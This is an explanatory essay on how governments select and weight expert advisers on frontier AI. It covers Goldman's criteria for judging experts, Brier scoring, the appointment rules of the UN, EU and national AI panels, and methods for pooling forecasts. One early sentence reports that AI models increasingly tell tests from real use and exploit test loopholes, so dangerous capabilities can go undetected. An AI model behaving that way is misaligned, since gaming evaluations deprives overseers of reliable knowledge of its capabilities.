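# Choosing and weighting expert advisers to governments on frontier AI

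## What an official has to judge when choosing an expert

An advisory panel on frontier AI is a group of people whom a government or international body appoints to advise it on what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do, what they may do next and what risks they carry. The public body keeps the power to decide. Several such panels were at work by 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 members. The European Union has one of 60 to support enforcement of its AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a research synthesis that governments started after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

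An official who sets up a panel has to decide whom to appoint, and then how much weight to give each member's opinion when members disagree. Both decisions are hard because the official is seeking advice on a subject he or she does not know, and so cannot check the advice by working out the answer.

### The questions that panels answer

Officials ask AI panels what systems can do now, what will happen, and what the government should do about it.

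Testing can often answer questions about present capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Anyone with access to the models and a set of timed tasks can repeat the measurement. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release.

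A forecast can be checked only after the period it covers. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the UN panel said in its preliminary report of July 2026 that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, which might bring tasks that take days or weeks within reach. A reader can check a year later whether the trend held. Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That may be an honest statement of ignorance, and elsewhere they draw on more specific forecasts, but nobody can score it because no outcome could contradict it. A forecast that outsiders can score needs an event they will recognise, a date and a probability.

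Warnings are also hard to judge, because if a government acts on one and the harm doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong or the action may have prevented the harm.

An expert's recommendation depends on values as well as facts. Suppose two advisers agree that a new model has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in its first year, and that delaying its release would prevent the incident. Because 5% is one in 20, delay is justified if the incident would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. An adviser who thinks it would be 100 times as bad will recommend waiting, while one who thinks it would be 10 times as bad will recommend release, even though they agree on the facts. If the incident then happens, that does not show the second adviser was mistaken, since both gave it the same 5% chance.

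Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this choice the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the UN panel, likewise calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

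The boundary is hard to keep. The UN panel's preliminary report nonetheless urged governments to strengthen international co-operation and invest in technical expertise, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Values also enter through definitions. Under the AI Act's *Article 68*, the EU panel advises on which models carry "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by a "significant impact" on the market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Measurement can show how large an impact is, but whether it is significant also depends on what people will tolerate.

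### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the standard account of how a layperson might choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman assumes that the layperson has no opinions about the field, or none they trust enough to use. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a layperson who lacks the experts' reasons for their conclusions may still have grounds to think that one expert has better reasons than the other.

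Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions. A novice mostly sees a person's reputation for expertise, which is different from the expertise itself. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice judge experts: the arguments they give, agreement among other experts, appraisals by their peers (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

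The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) reviews the same list in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and is much more pessimistic. He grants that people use such evidence and that it is relevant, but he argues that using it well in a live dispute takes the expertise that the novice lacks.

**Arguments.** Many statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this evidence delicate because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than he or she is. Levy goes further and expects prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Written exchanges would reduce the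 advantage of quick speech, but they would not help an official who cannot tell a sound rebuttal from one that merely looks sound.

**Agreement.** Counting heads seems safer, and Goldman used probability theory to show when it fails. Let H be a disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

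Say X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, and a novice who began at even odds should move to a probability of 2/3. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y reached the view separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 2, the product is 4, and the probability rises to 4/5. If Y believes whatever X believes, both parts of the second ratio equal 1 and the probability stays at 2/3. It also stays at 2/3 if Y follows X only some of the time, provided Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, and even a hundred such followers would not change it.

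Y's agreement with X adds some evidence even if Y is not wholly independent, as long as Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by examining X's reasons critically before accepting them. An official can at least ask panel members how they came to their views. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's argument, which he says rests on an illegitimate assumption and on a principle about non-independence that is not true in general. Levy's objection is practical. Scientists constantly and properly depend on one another; a biologist, for example, takes evolutionary theory partly on trust. Knowing when a field has too much of this dependence requires close knowledge of that field.

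**Credentials.** Goldman treats degrees, accreditation and professional ratings as another form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those members think fundamental. A doctorate is therefore good evidence of competence in a sound field, but weaker evidence when the whole field has gone wrong. Levy points out that in long disputes both sides usually have people with excellent credentials. One of his examples is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of those working to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials are also what appointing bodies can check most easily, so it matters whether they correlate with accuracy. Researchers have scored real experts to find out.

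**Interests and biases.** A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an adviser's judgement. Goldman notes that novices can often find out about such conflicts. He cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference does not by itself show how much was due to biased judgement and how much to companies choosing to fund the more promising drugs.

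Comparing two experts' interests helps only when one expert is freer of them than the other. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which ones are, and he suspects that this is the usual situation. Goldman himself thought a bias shared across a discipline was harder to spot than a personal one, because the colleagues a novice would consult share it. AI is vulnerable to this kind of bias. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that industry funds much of AI research and skews it towards commercial uses, at the expense of work on social effects.

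Goldman thought that an expert's **track record** might be the novice's best source of evidence. Judging past answers seems to require knowing the field, but he argued that a novice can still do it, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be open to everyone later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing in the street there on the day will know. A person who is repeatedly right about such things in advance has some special knowledge, and others can see this without acquiring the knowledge themselves. They can then extend some trust to the people whom the proven expert has trained or vouches for.

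Levy replies that in lasting disputes, the two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists, for example, still argue over whether the Covid lockdowns did more good than harm. He says that where the record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

This is a fair account of a citizen following a public dispute, but an official can do more to test experts. Goldman's own example of someone with no access to track records is a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to look them up. A ministry can ask candidates for written predictions and check them a year later, or set questions whose answers its own staff already know. Levy's argument still leaves the worry that questions with clear, early answers may be poor substitutes for the ones a government cares about most. His objections about independence and incentives are harder to answer,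 because judging these requires understanding how the field works, which a ministry cannot learn by waiting. The following sections use data to test how closely each of the five sources is associated with accuracy.

### Scoring a track record

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurately an expert forecasts events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the probability the expert stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the events. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

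The score depends on two separate qualities, calibration and informativeness. Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% probability, about 70% occur. Informativeness is how far the expert's judgements narrow the possibilities. For example, two experts might each give a probability that a serious security flaw will be found within a year in each of ten new AI models, three of which turn out to have one.

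| | Three models with a flaw | Seven models without | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30% | 30% | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| Expert B | 80% | 10% | (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.019 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events A put at 30% happened. B is slightly underconfident, because everything B put at 80% happened and nothing B put at 10% did. But B is more useful to an official with enough staff to inspect three of the models, because B's forecasts identify the three with flaws, while A's give no help in choosing. Anyone who knew only that about three models in ten have such flaws could match A's score of 0.21.

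The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an expert believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expert should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so experts minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. Ten events are also far too few to establish anyone's calibration, because luck alone can change the result a lot.

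### Selecting members and weighting their opinions

Selecting experts means deciding who sits on a panel, and weighting them means deciding how much each member's judgement counts towards the conclusion. A government could use track records for either, by leaving out people with poor scores or by appointing them and giving their estimates less weight. Even a well-selected panel can be badly weighted. For example, a panel balanced by country, sex and discipline can still publish a text that mainly reflects the views of the few people who wrote it.

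Neither the UN resolution nor the EU panel's rules (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, 2025) assign numerical weights to members, but experts' views still receive different weights in practice, as in the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to it, but Bengio and colleagues state that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" and that the national nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers took in reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so an objection they found unconvincing carried no weight. Bengio and colleagues also note that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any individual contributor, so readers cannot infer individual opinions from it.

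On the EU panel, much depends on who does the drafting. For each task, the European Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. If the task needs confidential documents from an AI company, the rapporteur must first get the backing of a third of the members, or 20 people on a panel of 60. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may then see the documents, so the other 57 members have to judge the result without seeing them.

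A vote gives every member equal weight, however sure they are. The EU panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, if a simple majority of its members (31 of 60) agree. Suppose each member votes for an alert when they think a danger is more likely than not. If 31 members put the danger at 55% and 29 put it at 5%, the panel sends the alert, although the average estimate is about 31%. If 29 members put it at 95% and 31 at 45%, there is no alert, although the average is about 69%. Members might vote for an alert at a much lower probability when the danger is grave, and then their votes would reflect their values as well as their estimates.

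The UN panel has used a stricter test. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it had been deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, The National reported. Such a rule gives extra weight to members who object. It makes the panel less likely to publish false claims but more likely to omit true ones that only some members have accepted so far, which is a real drawback when the subject is an emerging risk. The founding resolution did not set this rule or any other method for settling disagreements. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so writing its rules of procedure fell to its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, at most five of its 40 members.

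## How current AI panels appoint their members

The EU and the UN recruit their scientific panels by open application, the EU under a European Commission regulation and the UN under a General Assembly resolution. Governments nominate the advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UK government lists their names and posts in *International AI Safety Report*, a notice last updated in July 2025. Heads of government created two newer bodies: a Canadian council (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and a US task force (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

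| Body | Who chooses the members | Size and term | Qualifications and quotas | Industry ties and interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Candidates apply; the Commission appoints | 60 members; two years, renewable | PhD or equivalent experience; one to three nationals of each EU or EEA country, where suitable people apply | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; the Commission publishes declarations of interest |
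| UN scientific panel | Candidates apply; the Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints | 40 members; three years | "Outstanding expertise" in AI or related fields; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Company employees may serve; candidates must disclose conflicts of interest |
| International AI Safety Report panel | 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate | 33 seats | One seat for each nominating body | Nominees include a Sony executive |
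| Canada's National Council on AI | The prime minister | 13 members | Researchers, investors, business people and present or former officials | Members include founders of technology and investment firms |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The president chose the chair; a charter lists the others | 120 days to report | Mostly senior officials | External participants include a venture capitalist |

### From application to appointment

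The UN took applications for its AI panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. The work is unpaid. The *Open Call for Candidates* required a completed form and a CV of up to three pages. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. The resolution told him to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states.

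The open call defined expertise broadly. Candidates could specialise in AI itself, in its uses in fields such as health and agriculture, or in related subjects such as ethics and international law. The 40 people listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* include a physicist who studies radiation in space, a specialist in children's rights online and a journalist, the co-chair Maria Ressa. Only one of the short biographies, that of Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, mentions "frontier AI". Other members clearly know the subject, including the other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but a government with a question about the newest models could not assume that most members work on them.

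The EU sought a narrower group because its panel helps enforce a law on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) listed fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Applicants could include a statement from a public authority attesting to their expertise. The panel's work has also been specialised. The European Commission reports that on 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on how far models can be monitored and on AI systems that improve themselves.

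The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not appoint and can use it to replace members it dismisses. It appoints the chair and vice-chair after the members recommend candidates by majority vote. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës. Terms last two years, so the Commission can bring in new knowledge fairly often. However, terms are renewable, which gives a member who wants a second one a reason not to annoy the Commission.

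Each government was free to choose its own nominee for the International AI Safety Report, and the choices varied widely. By July 2025, governments and the three international organisations had filled 31 of the 33 seats, more than half of them with people who held posts in governments or international organisations. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom nominated chief scientific advisers, while Brazil, China and India nominated professors. The United States nominated a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Nominees are supposed to give critical comments on the report and also promote its findings in their own countries. This promotion may help the findings reach ministers, but it makes the nominees partly advocates for the text they are reviewing.

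### The vote on the UN list

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). At the same meeting the Assembly appointed two members of another UN body without a vote.

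The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, records no American complaint about a particular member. The result is therefore better evidence of how governments view a UN role in AI than of the quality of the 40 members.

Ukraine objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the other 39. Ukraine abstained and said it still supported the panel.

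Voting on each candidate separately would have let governments act on such concerns, but also block experts whose findings they expected to dislike. A country with many allies could have protected its own nominee.

### Limits by nationality

The UN's limit of two members per nationality could exclude very good candidates. If the ten best-qualified applicants had all been American, the UN would have had to reject eight. With 65 applicants for each place, though, it may have lost little expertise by choosing applicants further down the list. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

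Representation also has a purpose other than accuracy. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, told the Assembly that developing countries should have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Governments may be more willing to accept findings from a panel that includes members from their region.

If the aim is to collect judgements that differ from one another, nationality is a rough guide. People with the same training, data or employer tend to be wrong in the same direction, which statisticians call correlated errors. At least five UN members whom the list gives as citizens of other countries work at American universities or companies:

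- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia are both at Princeton.
- Hoda Heidari of Iran is at Carnegie Mellon.
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis is at Washington University in St. Louis.
- Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

Counting the two American members, at least seven people on the panel work for American institutions, although the nationality rule allows only two Americans. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation is more relevant to correlated errors than the nationality rule, and it may have had some effect, since Princeton and ETH Zürich each have exactly two members.

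The EU reserves places more strictly. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each of the 27 EU countries and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still covers the fields it needs. One place for each of these 30 countries would take up half of the 60-member panel. The published list includes members from all of them except Liechtenstein. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must come from the 30 countries, and 49 do. The other 11 include citizens of Canada, China, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

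Both panels also aim for a balance of women and men. Under the EU regulation, sex matters only in choosing between equally qualified candidates. The UN resolution lists gender balance among the general criteria, and the Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men.

### Ties to AI companies

The EU panel excludes anyone who, during the term, works for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Someone who left an AI company the day before the term began could therefore serve. Shares and past jobs are covered by the declaration of interest, in which members must report anything that others might reasonably think compromises their independence, including the relevant circumstances of close relatives. The secretariat publishes the declarations with members' CVs, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

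The UN relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. Candidates must report financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members must keep reporting them after appointment. However, the resolution does not say which conflicts would disqualify a candidate, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Members' biographies give their employers, but readers may not learn of shares, consulting fees or research grants.

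Those employers include Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank. The people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta would probably have had to give up their jobs to join the EU panel. The UN allows at most two members per affiliation but does not limit the total number of company employees. Twenty companies could fill all 40 places with two people each, if the members' nationalities also met the panel's rules.

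One argument for appointing company researchers is that they can see models before release and may know about unpublished failures. The EU keeps them off its panel and gives the panel a way to request company documents instead, but this works only if the panel knows what to request and the AI Office agrees that the request is necessary. The UN panel gets some of that knowledge directly from its members, but this means that some of them are assessing the industry that pays them.

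### Advisers in Britain, Canada and the United States

Unlike an advisory panel, the UK government's AI Taskforce carries out policy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced it in July, with a remit to transform public services and increase growth. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it. The government also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, into the same central office as the Taskforce. Putting those who measure AI's risks in the same office as those who promote its use should bring test results to the centre of government quickly, but it could also put pressure on the institute to play down results that would slow adoption.

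Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. An adviser in that position knows the institute's tests at first hand. But if the prime minister wanted to know whether those tests were any good, or whether the institute deserved more money, the adviser would be judging her own organisation. A rule that excluded only company employees would miss this conflict of interest.

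The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explained that Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, so she again had roles in both the body that tests models and the body that carries out policy. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office said the prime minister would get a new AI adviser in due course.

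Canada has several councils for different purposes. One gives technical advice to the innovation minister, one on labour first met on 5 October 2026, and the government started one on culture in March (Karadeglija 2026, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*). The National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on 2 October, is meant to advise the whole government. Its subjects include safety and the protection of democracy, but also faster adoption of AI and "fostering national champions", meaning large Canadian AI companies. Ministers remain responsible for decisions, and a small team in the Privy Council Office supports the council.

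The government describes the council's advice as independent, but Carney's office told Karadeglija that Carney would play an active role in setting its agenda. If a prime minister chooses both the members and the questions, the members may answer freely and still never discuss the risks he would prefer to avoid. The Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* pointed out that one member, Senator Thomas Pitfield, had been Carney's principal secretary and a Liberal campaign strategist.

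Some members also have business interests close to the subject. According to BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council*, Jordan Jacobs co-founded the investment firm Radical Ventures, Ajay Agrawal co-founded the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners, and Michelle Zatlyn co-founded the internet company Cloudflare. Investors may be well placed to judge which Canadian companies could grow, but they may also own stakes in companies that would gain from the policies they recommend. The council also includes academic researchers, such as Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance.

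In the United States, President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Hindustan Times, citing accounts of the charter, reports that his three vice-chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an undersecretary of defence and the head of the federal personnel office. It also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The charter also lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, as external participants. Sacks left the adviser post when his time as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

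The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. Its members hold their seats mainly because of the offices they run. They can get agencies to act, but they will need others to tell them what the models can do, so their staff and the people their staff consult will choose the experts.

The technology executives sit on a different presidential body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump set it up by executive order, with Sacks as a co-chair, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Its first 13 members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory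 Council*. The White House planned to expand the council to 24 members.

The main American law on such bodies is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. Whether the Super Intelligence Force is exempt may depend on how much say Sacks and Rice have in its decisions.

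The balance requirement concerns opinions, so company heads can sit on a committee as long as people with other views do too. But a balanced committee may not reflect how opinion is divided among specialists. Suppose 90% of qualified specialists think a model is safe to release and 10% think it is dangerous. A committee with five members from each side represents both views, but a minister who counted its votes would think the field was evenly split. A nine-to-one committee would reflect the field better, though it might give the dissenter too little time to explain what the others had missed.

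### Accuracy and weighting in the rules

The EU regulation, the UN resolution and the UN's open call do not include a record of accurate judgement among their criteria. The EU regulation comes closest by requiring "an ability to carry out activities diligently, accurately and objectively", but it doesn't specify how a candidate would prove this. The UN's call lists "foresight and scenario-building" among the relevant fields, but a person can be an expert in foresight methods without having made accurate forecasts.

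Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the two panels rely mainly on credentials and other people's opinions of the candidate, and they also check for conflicts of interest. Their criteria omit track records, perhaps the best of the five. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did praise Lord Vallance's "track record of delivery" when the Cabinet Office announced his appointment, but he was referring to programmes such as the Vaccines Taskforce during the Covid-19 pandemic. That is a good reason to put someone in charge of a delivery unit, but it is not a record of scored predictions.

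The EU regulation sets no weights for members' opinions, but the panel adopts its own rules of procedure by majority vote, in agreement with its secretariat, which the Commission's services run. These rules may allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Members who don't respond would then count as supporting the proposal, even if they hadn't read it.

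When the Commission picks members for a task, the regulation requires it to consider expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. This is the closest the regulation comes to weighting members by competence, but the Commission need not consider how accurate their earlier work was. By the end of the first two-year term, it will have a set of opinions to compare with events. Unless members record their own estimates, however, the comparison will show how well the panel did but not which members were right.

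UNRIC reported that Britain's representative at the UN asked the panel's new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. Publishing these procedures would at least let governments see whether all 40 members supported a finding or merely did not object to it.

An expert's views can also carry more weight if the expert sits on several bodies. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of both the EU panel and Canada's new council. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras sits on the UN panel and is India's nominee to the International AI Safety Report. If all four bodies give the same warning, a minister should therefore find out who drafted each text before counting it as four separate judgements.

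## The mathematics of combining expert opinions

When several experts give different numbers, an official can pick one, average them all, or give some more weight than others. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of averaging to Francis Galton, who found at a 1906 ox-judging competition that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's actual weight. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger published the first general analysis of how to weight forecasts. The theory covers experts who answer the same question with a number, so a panel that produces only agreed text cannot use it.

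### Error and disagreement

Suppose three advisers estimate how many serious AI incidents a country will record next year. They say 8, 14 and 20, and the true number turns out to be 11.

| | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| Second adviser | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Third adviser | 20 | 81 | 36 |
| Average of the column | 14 | 33 | 24 |

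The average estimate, 14, is wrong by 3, so its squared error is 9. This equals the advisers' average squared error (33) minus the variance of their estimates (24).

The same is true for any set of estimates. Let x be one expert's estimate, m the average of all the estimates and y the truth. Each expert's error has two parts, x − y = (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (x − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(x − m)(m − y).

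Averaged over the experts, the last term is zero, because the distances from the average, x − m, add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − m)².

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and applies it to probabilities, where the squared errors are Brier scores. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the identity also holds for weighted averages if the same weights apply to all the terms.

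The identity needs no assumption about the experts, who may be biased or copy one another. But as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, it guarantees only that the squared error of the average is no greater than the experts' average squared error. The best expert may still do better than the average. If the third adviser had said 32 instead of 20, the average would have been 18 and its squared error 49, compared with 9 for each of the first two advisers.

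That change would also have raised the spread from 24 to 104, so the advisers would have disagreed more and their average would have been less accurate. The average of their individual squared errors would have risen even more, from 33 to 153. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) uses a similar example to rebut Scott Page's claim that large diversity implies small error. An official therefore can't improve a panel just by adding people who disagree with it, because the new members also have to be reasonably accurate.

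### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Two common ways to combine experts' probabilities are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the experts' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).

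The two rules give similar answers when nobody is close to certain. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses the example of a meteorologist advising the governor of Florida, with three hurricane models that give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%.

The linear and logarithmic pools differ much more when one expert gives an extreme probability. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The linear pool gives about 25%. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which are 1/999 and 1. This is the same as taking the square root of the product of the odds, which gives about 0.032, or a probability of 3%.

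The choice of rule can therefore determine what a panel reports about rare catastrophes. If one adviser puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million and another at 10%, the linear pool is 5% and the logarithmic pool is 0.03%, about 150 times lower.

Which pool is better depends on why the first adviser's number is so low. If the adviser knows a good reason the disaster can't happen, the logarithmic pool makes use of that knowledge. If the adviser is overconfident, the logarithmic pool lets one person nearly overrule everyone else, and an adviser who says 0% forces the pooled probability to zero. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) avoided this zero problem in its tests of several pooling methods by raising any individual probability below 1 in 10,000 to that level. The linear pool suits an official who thinks one of the two advisers is right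 but has no idea which.

Another advantage of the logarithmic pool, explained in *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011), is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose the experts who said 0.1% and 50% both see a test result that is twice as likely if the event is coming than if it is not, so each doubles their odds. The logarithmic pool rises to 6% whether the experts update before the official pools their forecasts or the official pools first and then updates. The linear pool gives 33% in the first case and 40% in the second.

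Both rules give an answer between the experts' lowest and highest probabilities, but sometimes the right answer is higher than any expert's. Kahn considers an event with a prior probability of 50%, to which two slightly overconfident experts give 70% and 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the experts have nearly the same evidence, and his model gives 76%. If their errors are independent, each expert's evidence strengthens the other's, and the model gives 88%. Goldman reasoned in the same way about experts who agree independently.

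For this reason, a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too cautious. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that such a pool is always too spread out, and reports no consensus on the best method. In Kahn's simulations with ten experts, linear pooling did significantly worse than his model when correlation was low, but about as well when it reached 0.5. Treating the experts as independent worked well only if they were, and its scores fell steeply as correlation and the number of experts increased. An official who doesn't know how much evidence the experts share is therefore safer averaging their forecasts than treating them as independent.

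### Correlated errors

Averaging works best when experts' errors cancel out. Suppose n experts are unbiased, meaning that each is as likely to err upwards as downwards by the same amounts. Suppose too that their errors all have variance s² and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The sum of the errors then has a variance of ns² from the experts individually and n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

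s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding experts shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. With r = 0.3, even an unlimited number of experts leaves 30% of one expert's variance.

A more intuitive measure is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate. The average of k independent experts has variance s²/k. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

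k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which can never exceed 1/r. For 60 experts with r = 0.3, k is 60/18.7, or 3.2.

| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

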